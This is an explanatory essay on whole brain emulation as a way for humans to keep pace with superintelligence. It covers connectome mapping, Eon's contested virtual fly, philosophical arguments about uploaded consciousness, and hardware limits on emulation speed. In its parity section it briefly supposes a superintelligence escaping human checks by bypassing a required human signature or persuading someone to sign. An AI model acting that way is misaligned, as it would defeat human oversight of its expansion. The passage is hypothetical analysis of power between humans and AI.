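# Whole brain emulation as a route to human parity with superintelligence

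## What whole brain emulation is and why it is proposed as a way to keep up with AI

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its internal causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would, for the same reasons. Nobody has yet done this for any animal. A human whose mind ran this way would be called an uploaded human, or upload. Many of the scientists working towards emulation want to use it to study the brain and test treatments. Some people want it because they expect superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly all intellectual work, and they see uploading as a way for humans to keep up.

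Proponents of uploading worry that even if humans lived comfortably beside a harmless superintelligence, no human could follow the reasoning behind its conclusions about science, law or politics. People could ask for explanations, but they would have no independent way to tell a fair simplification from a misleading one. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argued in 2023 that no group of humans working tools by hand could compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do. Uploading is meant to close this gap by moving humans onto the kind of hardware that AI runs on, where, proponents argue, they could become faster, more numerous and more capable.

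### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, terms that people often use interchangeably, because a program can imitate a person without containing anything like that person's mind. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The distinction goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

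Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. The difference arises because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same text.

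This difference determines whether the person keeps pace with a superintelligence or a separate program does. A fast, clever program that talks like a certain person adds nothing to that person's own understanding. The proposal only works if the person's memory, judgement and motives carry over to the emulation, including in situations where there is no record of how the person behaves. Life alongside a superintelligence would consist largely of such situations.

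Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* lists, as a minimum, a wiring diagram, some of the brain's non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the question as strictly empirical. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and they warn that a model can meet their minimum criteria for an emulation and still be inaccurate.

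### Recording, mapping and running a brain

To build an emulation, researchers record the activity of neurons in living animals, map the wiring of a dead brain, and then run a model that fits both.

Researchers can record neurons' activity with inserted electrodes, or they can engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. Electrodes detect single electrical spikes with millisecond precision, but usually from a few thousand cells at most. Filming can capture up to about a million cells in mouse cortex, but often at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes in many types of neuron. The recordings provide values that can't be worked out from wiring alone, such as how readily a neuron fires, and can be used to test the finished model. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded spikes from even 90% of the neurons across a whole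 brain in any organism. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the 300 or so neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. According to Schons, the worm figure falls below a third when the animal is free to crawl, because its head moves too much for current software to follow.

Mapping a brain destroys it, because technicians preserve it chemically and cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick. They image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a record of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that the first connectome of a complete adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, took 33 person-years of correction. The cost per neuron has fallen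 from roughly $16,500 for the original worm map to around $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Only fragments of mammalian brains have been mapped. The largest mouse piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is about the same size, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

To emulate a brain, programmers represent each neuron as an equation and link the equations so that they affect one another. Size is no longer the main obstacle. In 2024, a group at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of real speed. But the group had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, and it gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few.

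Mapping a brain's wiring is easier than recording its activity, because fixed tissue can sit under a microscope for years, while light and electrodes reach only part of a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore regard a mammalian connectome as hard but feasible, but expect complete recordings of a mammalian brain to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would therefore probably depend on predicting each neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably. Researchers would learn the rules for these predictions in worms, fish and flies, then apply them to a human wiring map.

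Forecasts vary. The Allen Institute in Seattle, where one of the report's authors works, said in May 2026 that full fly and zebrafish emulations might take three to eight years and a human one a few decades. Superintelligence may well come before a human emulation does.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had uploaded a fly. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), announced this in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, along with a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Millions of people saw the claim, but it was wrong, or at best used "uploaded" in a very weak sense.

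Eon's engineers joined together parts that other groups had already published, as they explain in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain was a model by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, whose lead author now works at Eon. It uses one of the simplest equations for a spiking neuron, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

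τ · dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + input

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting level and τ a constant that sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike raises the voltage of downstream neurons if the connection is excitatory and lowers it if the connection is inhibitory, in proportion to the number of synapses. The researchers took everything from the connectome or earlier work except one number, the strength per synapse.

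The body was NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints in a physics simulator. It exchanged information with the brain model every 15 milliseconds. If the fly's leg touched sugar, the program switched on the matching taste neurons, and activity spread through the brain model. The program then read a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body and number more than 1,000 in a real fly. It turned their activity into instructions such as go forward, turn or groom. Controllers trained separately to imitate fly movement carried out these instructions. Eon also added a model of the fly's visual system, but the company described its activity in a post as somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did.

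Andregg cited "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining the number. Eon's technical post did not explain it either, as the Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates pointed out in The Verge's article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). The number matches a result in Shiu and colleagues' paper, though Andregg did not link the two. Shiu and colleagues activated each of 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding area in the model and checked whether this set off a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They then used light to activate the same neurons in living flies and see whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted a lift for 11 types, and 10 of those predictions (91%) were right. It predicted no lift for the other 95 types and was wrong about 4.

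That makes 101 correct out of 106, or 95%, which is the figure Wright attributes to Eon in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*. Both 91% and 95% sound better than they are, because most neuron types do not lift the proboscis. Answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, and the model missed 4 of the 14 types that do lift it. More importantly, the test covered a single reflex in a model without a body. If the 91% came from this test, it does not mean that the virtual fly acts like a real one 91% of the time.

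The brain model is still an achievement, because it shows that the connectome carries a good deal of information about function. With the true wiring, sugar signals reached the proboscis motor neuron in every run. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, the signals reached it in only 1 of 100 runs. However, one neuron type that matters for feeding in living flies did nothing in the model, and a follow-up experiment suggested that it works through neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

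The embodied fly is weaker evidence than the brain model on its own, because the body could already walk, groom and feed. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) points out that if a three-line script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) replaced the connectome, the video would look much the same. Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington came close to demonstrating this when they connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between the two. The fly walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The comparison is inexact because their method relied more on training than Eon's did, judging by Eon's own account of its fly. Still, if a worm's connectome can make a fly's body walk, walking is very weak evidence of which brain is controlling the body.

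Evidence that a fly has been uploaded would be a match between the model's internal workings and the animal's. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), from a non-profit that supports brain emulation, proposes checking whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, whether its internal compass behaves the same way, and whether it holds the memories of an individual animal. Eon's fly could not pass the last test. It combines data from several animals, and its neurons have no rules for changing their connections, so it cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged. The same limitation would defeat the purpose of a human upload, since a person who cannot learn could not keep up with a superintelligence.

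People at Eon have since qualified the claim that they uploaded a fruit fly, to varying degrees. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was not "a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Andregg stood by the claim but added that uploading comes in levels. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had warned against announcing an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

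Commenters on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* debated a more serious defence of rough emulations. Artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and brains evolved to run on much noisier parts, so perhaps a crude copy would be good enough. The reply was that systematic omissions, unlike random errors, don't tend to cancel out. For example, a tiny dose of LSD alters one kind of signalling all over the brain and changes a person's state of mind. A model that left out a signalling pathway could look fine until that pathway mattered. The reply seems right for human uploads, where the most important errors may be in character or judgement and hard to see from outside.

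The most useful development since then is a better map of a fly's nervous system, published in September 2026. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps the wiring of a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. It covers 166,700 neurons and is the largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Eon's map had no nerve cord, where some 15,000 neurons turn a command like "forward" into coordinated steps, so the new map removes one reason for using a pre-trained body.

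Hobbyists soon posted videos of the "fly brain" playing the rhythm game Beat Saber and running Doom. Mineault, a neuroscience writer, reviewed the demos with available source code and found that most of them did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. Some put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, and the Beat Saber fly had learned one track and made little use of visual input. Mineault concluded that, as of mid-September, nobody had uploaded a fly. Getting the full loop to work through an intact connectome remains a research problem, because the connectome gives the number of synapses between neurons but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or each cell's electrical properties.

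### Why upload instead of improving the brain

If emulating a fly is this hard, humans might do better to improve the brains they have. Biological enhancement, such as drugs or genetic changes, could raise human intelligence somewhat. Brain-computer interfaces, implants that pass signals directly between neurons and machines, could give people quicker access to AI tools. Neither requires copying a brain, and both could plausibly help sooner.

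The argument against relying on brain-computer interfaces is that they leave the brain, the slowest part of the system, unchanged. It would still send signals at biological speed, have to fit inside a skull, and exist only once. Buterin expects interfaces to cut the back-and-forth between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds, which would be a large gain, but the thinking between messages would take as long as before.

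If a tenth of the work on a problem has to go through a person's head, then even with a computer that does the rest instantly, the pair will finish at most ten times sooner than the person working alone. For a thousandfold gain, the person's share has to shrink to a thousandth. By then the person is mostly approving conclusions that the machine reached, which is the situation uploading was supposed to avoid.

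The philosopher David Chalmers concludes in *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper, that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run, humans will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". One way is to scan a brain and load the result into a computer. Another is to replace the brain gradually, using tiny devices that each attach to a neuron, learn its function and take its place, until nothing biological is left. On this second path, implants and uploading are more like earlier and later stages of the same process than rivals. Buterin similarly puts interfaces first, with biological improvements alongside them and uploading as a possible later step that merges the two.

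A person whose mind ran as software could in principle move it to faster machines, start a second copy, or add memory and processing power, none of which a biological brain allows. This makes uploading the most scalable of the three routes. But a perfect emulation of an ordinary person would start out exactly as clever as that person, so Chalmers speaks of uploading a brain and *then* enhancing it. The emulation would also need a great deal of hardware (probably a large data centre for one human-scale model, on Schons's estimate), and whoever controlled that hardware would have considerable power over the person running on it.

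Even if an emulation kept up with AI, it might not be conscious or be the same person as the original, so it is unclear whether any human would have kept up. Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious, but he is unsure whether it would be the same person and would hesitate before any procedure that destroyed the original brain. The neuroscientists Karl Friston and Anil Seth are more doubtful about consciousness. Wright reports that Friston considers it a category error to infer experience from a simulation, and that Seth draws a comparison with simulating a rainstorm, which does not make the computer wet.

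Some advocates of this route have a company or programme to promote. Andregg makes the most direct pitch, and Andregg's company, Eon, wants to persuade investors of it. Andregg argues that, by default, a few laboratories will build opaque AI systems and everyone else will have to hope that these are aligned, meaning that their goals include what humans would want on reflection. In Andregg's view, an upload would have a human's values from the start and could "run faster than real time and keep up with AI", because transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. That figure compares individual components, but a computer needs very many transistor operations to reproduce what one neuron does, and the Fudan model ran 120 times slower than a brain. Shiu has both led engineering at Eon and co-written the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, so even the field's main survey is not wholly independent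 of the company. Buterin promotes a programme called "d/acc", which favours technologies that protect people, and counts uploading among them because a mind in a computer can have backups.

Chalmers made the argument years before Eon's fly and without a company behind it. Schons, who led the report project, took up brain emulation mainly in the hope of limiting the risks from advanced AI. Schons still thinks many people alive today will see a human brain run on a computer, but is now less certain that emulation would help with AI, given how fast AI is developing.

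## What parity with a superintelligence would mean, and for whom

Uploading alone gives nobody parity with a superintelligence, because an emulation starts out only as clever as its original. An uploaded person has capability parity only if they can do, understand and decide about as well as the superintelligence across nearly all intellectual work. They must also do so in the same amount of clock time, since someone who reaches the right answer forty years late has not kept up. The work also has to be the person's own. Anyone could get equally good answers by asking the superintelligence, but they would then depend on it completely.

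A person would have to become a superintelligence to match one, by the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises, applies the term to any mind that far outperforms humans in almost every field, whether it began as a program or as a brain.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

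Researchers could run an emulation faster or make many copies of it, but to improve the quality of its thinking, they would have to redesign it. That is harder because they would need to know which changes to a brain make it think better, and they could copy a brain accurately without learning that.

Speeding up one mind usually helps more than adding minds. In an example from the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact online ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Groups do have an advantage when their members know different things and approach problems differently, but copies of a single person would start without those differences.

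Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually produce the others. For example, a team of very fast uploaded neuroscientists might work out how to make themselves cleverer. He may well be right, but that is limited comfort to people trying to keep up, because the superintelligence would already be cleverer in the way the team was still trying to achieve.

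### A fast dog and a thousand mathematicians

A dog's mind is the usual example of the limits of speed. Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in under nine hours, but hardly anyone would expect human insight to result. Bostrom, in *FAQ* (1998), used the same example to distinguish "weak" superintelligence, a sped-up human mind, from "strong" superintelligence, which is also better in quality, though he warned that the distinction might not be clear-cut.

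A year earlier, Bostrom's *Genius dogs* (1997) had half-jokingly suggested a way to get genius out of dogs. A trainer teaches twenty poodles to carry out the elementary steps of a computer program by pressing a paw in response to coloured lights. Someone then uploads the poodles, speeds them up enormously and has them run a program for general intelligence, written on a virtual tape, so that the kennel as a whole performs feats of genius. When one dog gets bored and makes a mistake, the others outvote it and it receives a virtual electric shock.

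Sandberg replied in *Re: Genius dogs* (1997) that extra speed lets a mind solve more problems in a given time but does not improve its solutions, so an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. Bostrom's kennel does not really contradict this. It would produce brilliant ideas, but no dog in it would have them, because the intelligence would lie in the program that used the dogs as hardware.

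A person could end up in the same position as the poodles. A human with enough paper and time can carry out any computation step by step, so a fast enough upload could in principle work through a superintelligence's program by hand and arrive at the same answers. The upload would match the superintelligence's output but understand almost none of it, so output alone is a poor test of parity.

Still, people can invent concepts, write them down and build on them for centuries, which a dog cannot do at any speed, so a sped-up human might get much further than the example of a sped-up dog suggests. Nobody knows whether there is a threshold above humans, like the one between dogs and humans, that no amount of time would let a human cross.

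Adding more minds has a similar weakness. A thousand average mathematicians could work through a long list of cases much faster than one exceptional mathematician, but they might never have the idea that makes the list unnecessary. A thousand copies of one average mathematician would all have average ability, whereas a thousand different mathematicians would usually include some exceptional ones. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand mathematicians picked at random will typically be about three standard deviations above the mean.

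Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about whether larger numbers of people have produced more genius. Phil Goetz pointed out that the world may now have a thousand times as many composers as in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, with better training, yet it does not have a thousand Mozarts. Using four lists of important advances, Goetz also estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Goetz blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot read or even notice most of what others produce. Other commenters thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene described publishing a simple experiment and then finding each later one far more complicated. The historical record fits both explanations, and under either one, a thousand times as many researchers would make fewer than a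 thousand times as many discoveries.

### How close is close enough

A competent mathematician can often check, line by line, a proof that only an exceptional one would have thought of. The competent mathematician lacks capability parity with the exceptional one, but does not have to take the result on trust. Similarly, anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those two factors from 8,051 takes longer.

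For many purposes, people may not need to match a superintelligence's output. To tell its fair simplifications from its misleading ones, they mainly need to be able to check its claims. A fast upload could read a very long proof in a reasonable time, and a team of copies could divide it up. In mathematics, at least, uploads might therefore be able to check a superintelligence's claims without any redesign.

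Most advice is harder to check than a proof, because a proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it. Suppose a superintelligence recommends a tax law. An uploaded economist could confirm every statement in the recommendation and still miss a better law that the superintelligence had left out. To notice the omission, the economist would have to think of the better law, which a mere checker can't do. So the lower standard protects people much better against false claims than against omissions.

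Bargaining probably requires less intelligence than discovery. Negotiators need to know what the other side wants, what will happen if the talks fail, and whether the other side will keep its promises. They also need something to bargain with, which intelligence does not guarantee.

Whatever the standard for parity, uploads would have to keep meeting it. Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones at ever shorter intervals. If an AI's ability, on some suitable measure, doubled every six months and each improvement reached uploads a year late, uploads would always have a quarter of the AI's ability.

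### Ability without power, and power without ability

Parity of power with a superintelligence means being no more subject to its decisions than it is to yours. People can have parity of power without parity of capability, and vice versa.

Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* describes tens of thousands of uploaded people who live on a privately owned server, where they take jobs, fall in love and do research. However able they are, they exist only as long as the server's owner chooses to run them. In Karnofsky's hopeful version, the law requires a prepaid contract that can keep each of them running for at least 100 years from the birth of the person they were copied from. It also forbids the owner from significantly changing their surroundings without their consent. Without such a law, owners could experiment on them or force them to work. If the owner were a superintelligence, the uploads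 might equal it in every intellectual task and still be dominated by it, because it could interfere with them at will, even if it never did.

Humans could also have power over a superintelligence without matching its ability. Suppose the superintelligence cannot expand its data centres without a human signature, and humans cannot run their electricity grid without the superintelligence. Each side could seriously harm the other by refusing to cooperate, even though the humans understand far less.

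Such an arrangement probably would not last. Vinge argues that a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly would surely find a way out, given years of the prisoner's own time. A superintelligence might find a substitute for the human signature, or persuade someone to sign. Capability parity does not guarantee parity of power, but people would find parity of power hard to keep without equal capabilities.

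### Every person, a few delegates, or humanity as a whole

If everyone had capability parity, each person could check the superintelligence's claims without relying on anyone else. This is the most demanding version, since billions of people would have to agree to be uploaded and enhanced. A more modest plan would upload a few delegates to check the claims for everyone. The rest of humanity would then have to trust delegates whose reasoning they could not follow, much as they would otherwise have to trust the AI.

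Delegates would at least begin with human values and a human past, but Vinge warned that amplifying the intelligence of individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite", because people evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Karnofsky expects digital people to become the dominant political and military players because of their numbers and speed, and probably to decide what biological humans' lives are like. Consulting the public would be difficult too. A delegate running a thousand times faster than the voters would experience a wait of almost three years for an answer that took the voters a day.

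Humanity as a whole could have parity even if no single person did. Nobody understands every part of an airliner, but companies build airliners by dividing the work among specialists. Uploaded and biological people might together match a superintelligence in the same way. Collective parity is probably the easiest kind to reach, but it would help an ordinary person only if the institutions that held it were accountable to that person. For people who chose to remain unaltered, Vinge hoped at best for benign treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

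### Would the upload be anyone?

If an emulation of someone called Dave had no experiences, or had them but was not Dave, Dave would not have reached parity with a superintelligence. Chalmers uses the gradual replacement of a brain to argue that an upload could be conscious and the same person as the original.

For consciousness, the argument assumes that each neuron gives way to a silicon device that produces exactly the same outputs from the same inputs. Dave therefore behaves as before throughout, and goes on saying that he is conscious. Chalmers considers what might happen to Dave's experience along the way:

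- It might vanish suddenly. Then a single neuron would have made all the difference or, if engineers replaced that neuron in smaller pieces, a single tiny piece of it. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.
- It might fade. Then at some stage Dave might be seeing in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Dave would be badly out of touch with his own experience, although his brain was working exactly as it always had.
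- It might stay. Chalmers thinks this by far the most plausible, and concludes that a fully silicon Dave would be conscious.

On this view, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. Chalmers accepts that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, but argues that a simulated computer really is a computer. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like the rainstorm or the computer.

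The upload could be conscious without being Dave. A twin who matched him molecule for molecule would have the same kind of experiences and still be someone else. So Chalmers uses gradual replacement again, this time changing 1% of the brain each month. After one month Dave is surely still Dave. If that holds for every later month too, the wholly silicon system after 100 months is also Dave. An opponent can answer that the small changes add up, and that Dave survives to a lesser and lesser degree. Chalmers replies that brains naturally replace their matter over the years, so if gradual replacement slowly kills people, this natural process may too.

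Chalmers is much less sure that a person would survive having their brain scanned and destroyed. If a scan left the brain intact, biological Dave would naturally regard digital Dave as a copy, and it is hard to see why destroying biological Dave should turn the copy into the original. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% leaned towards the view that a person would survive teletransportation into new matter, and 31% towards the view that the person would die. This is awkward for the uploading proposal, because the mapping methods that laboratories are developing destroy the brain, and nobody knows how to do the gradual replacement that Chalmers is confident about.

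An upload would also need enhancement to reach parity. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown so much could have with its original self.

### The biological reply

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth objects that the replacement could never begin, because no silicon device could do everything a neuron does. For example, some neurons appear to fire to clear their own metabolic waste, so a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* adds an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by diffusing through cell membranes, and silicon neurons would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places.

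If the replacements do not match, the brain will work and behave differently, and Chalmers can no longer argue from unchanged behaviour to unchanged experience. Seth also cites the philosopher Ned Block, who thinks the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on living tissue, Dave's experience would change as the tissue was replaced, and Dave might not notice. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith suggests that one thing lost could be the electrical oscillations across the membranes of living brain cells, which artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce.

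Seth's objection works better against the replacement story than against emulation itself. A computer model needs no metabolism to calculate how waste products build up and when they will make a neuron fire. It can also calculate the spread of nitric oxide, though including these processes takes more computing power. Seth replies that such a model would simulate the brain's processes without carrying them out. Seth also sees a contradiction in the hopes of would-be uploaders, because needing an exquisitely detailed emulation suggests that something other than computation matters. But the need for detail might only mean that the brain's computation is intricate.

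Even so, the objection seriously weakens Chalmers's case. Without the replacement argument, he is left mainly with the point that nobody has found a principled reason why neurons could support consciousness and silicon could not. That is a reason to keep an open mind, but a weak basis for letting someone destroy your brain. Seth concedes that the biological view is a minority one and that there is no conclusive argument for it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, rejects the replacement argument but also finds no compelling case that consciousness requires a living, self-maintaining body. A solar-powered robot that repaired its own shell and made its own spare parts might count as self-maintaining anyway.

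If the biological view were right, how much parity remained would depend on which version of it was true. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) distinguishes two versions. On one, consciousness requires an ability that ordinary computers can never have. Emulations would then lack it too, and might be poor copies of the people they came from. But if a superintelligence were already running on ordinary computers, the missing ability could hardly be essential to most intellectual work, so emulations might still match the superintelligence at that work.

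In the other version, computers could do everything a conscious being does without feeling anything. Schwitzgebel doubts this, partly because consciousness would then make no difference to how well a mind learns, plans or cooperates. If it were true, uploads could reach full capability parity without experiencing anything. Karnofsky, who expects accurate emulations to be conscious, thinks that unconscious ones would still be enormously productive, believe they were conscious, and largely determine the future of biological humans. They could therefore check a superintelligence's claims on behalf of living people, provided that they kept their originals' values. But anyone who had given up a living brain to keep pace would be dead, even if the upload reported that the procedure had succeeded.

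## Running an emulated mind faster

Speed is the easiest enhancement to give an uploaded person, because it doesn't require understanding how thinking works. The computer does the same calculations in the same order and finishes them sooner. The speedup is the number of seconds the person experiences per second of clock time, so someone running at ten times human speed would fit ten days' thinking into one.

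Transistors may be a billion times faster than neurons, as Andregg pointed out, but a mind running on them would not think a billion times faster. The largest brain simulations with measured speeds run many times slower than a living brain. On the kind of computers that AI companies use, a human emulation could probably reach only a few times human speed.

### Why a fast transistor does not make a fast mind

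Each synapse in a brain is a separate piece of machinery, and they all work at once. A computer has far fewer processors than a brain has synapses, so each processor has to simulate many synapses in turn.

Brain models commonly advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A model that updated each of a human brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses at every step would make 10¹⁸ updates per second of experience. One processor making a billion updates a second would need about 32 years to simulate that second.

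Programmers can avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies the number of synapses by an average firing rate of 0.1 to 2 times a second, and estimates that 18 to 640 trillion signals cross the brain's synapses each second. At a billion signals a second, the lone processor would still take between five hours and a week to emulate one second of experience.

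Even a billion signals a second is a generous estimate, because a processor's useful operations each take many ticks of its clock. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives figures for NVIDIA's A100, an AI chip. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but reading from the nearest shared memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks.

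### The processing limit and the messaging limit

The amount of calculation sets one ceiling on speed:

speedup ≤ usable operations per second ÷ operations per experienced second

If an emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations for each second of experience and the computer can do 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, the emulated person can run at most ten times faster than real time.

A brain simulation can run at a small fraction of a supercomputer's theoretical peak speed. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The simulation sustained 24.44 quadrillion calculations a second, about 1% of the roughly 2.2 quintillion that the 18,432 nodes it used could theoretically perform.

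The other ceiling comes from messages between chips. Each chip advances its own neurons by a short interval, lists the ones that fired, sends the list to the chips holding the receiving neurons, and adds the signals that arrive from elsewhere. It can't safely go far ahead until those signals are in, because one of them might make a neuron fire. So:

speedup ≤ simulated interval between message exchanges ÷ network delay

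If the chips exchange messages every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and each exchange takes 5 microseconds of clock time, the emulation can run at most 20 times faster than real time (0.1 ms ÷ 5 µs = 20), even with infinitely fast processors. Adding chips raises the processing limit, but it does not raise the messaging limit and may lower it by making messages travel further.

Engineers can lengthen the interval somewhat, up to the shortest delay between neurons on different machines. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) puts the delay at a fraction of a millisecond between close neighbours and several milliseconds between neurons in different brain regions. If all close neighbours shared a machine, the machines might need to exchange messages only once per simulated millisecond, and the same network would allow a speedup of 200. But a human brain region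 can have far too many neurons for one machine, so some close neighbours will have to be on different machines.

Feng and colleagues use the longer delays in another way. In their model, messages had an average of about 76 steps before they were due, so their software sends urgent messages at once and uses spare capacity to send the others early. This scheduling keeps the network busy, but the simulation must still wait for messages due at the next step.

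No network can carry messages faster than light. Light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre in a microsecond, so a message takes at least half a microsecond to cross a 100-metre hall. If the emulation had to send messages across the hall once every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, it could run at no more than 200 times real speed, even before counting delays from switches and processing.

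A better layout would keep neighbouring neurons close together, as the brain does. At 10,000 times human speed, two neurons with a signal delay of 0.1 milliseconds in the brain could be connected by at most 2 metres of fibre, and regions with a delay of 5 milliseconds by at most 100 metres. At a million times human speed, those distances shrink to 2 centimetres and 1 metre, so the hardware for a very fast mind would have to be physically small.

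### How fast brain simulations run

The speed record for brain simulation is 22.7 times real time, which Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) reached in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* by simulating the neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortex. Their model, a standard test of simulators, has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, with wiring statistics from rats and cats. Each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time took about 4.4 microseconds to compute. The previous record, from 2023, was 20 times real time on custom-built hardware.

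Schöfmann and colleagues used four Graphcore chips. With eight, the speedup fell to 15.6 at best, because the extra messages took more time than the extra chips saved. According to the paper, modellers hope for a speedup of 100, which would let them study learning over days or weeks. Each step would then have to finish in one microsecond, but a single hop between nodes on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds.

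Larger models run slower than real time. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues simulated patches from 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, 4.13 million neurons in all, on 32 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on). The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time.

In November 2025, American and Japanese researchers presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It divides each neuron's branches into many compartments and tracks the voltage and ion flows in each, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that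 one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the project, told GeekWire that the run showed only that simulations of this size are feasible, and that a realistic model would need far more experimental data.

The Fudan group's human-scale model has 86 billion neurons, each a single point that adds up its inputs and fires. These are much simpler than the neurons in the Fugaku model. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds on 14,012 GPUs, with neurons firing seven times a second on average. Schons gives a slower speed for the 2024 work, 1/120th of real time. This may be because more neurons were active, since every extra spike means more messages.

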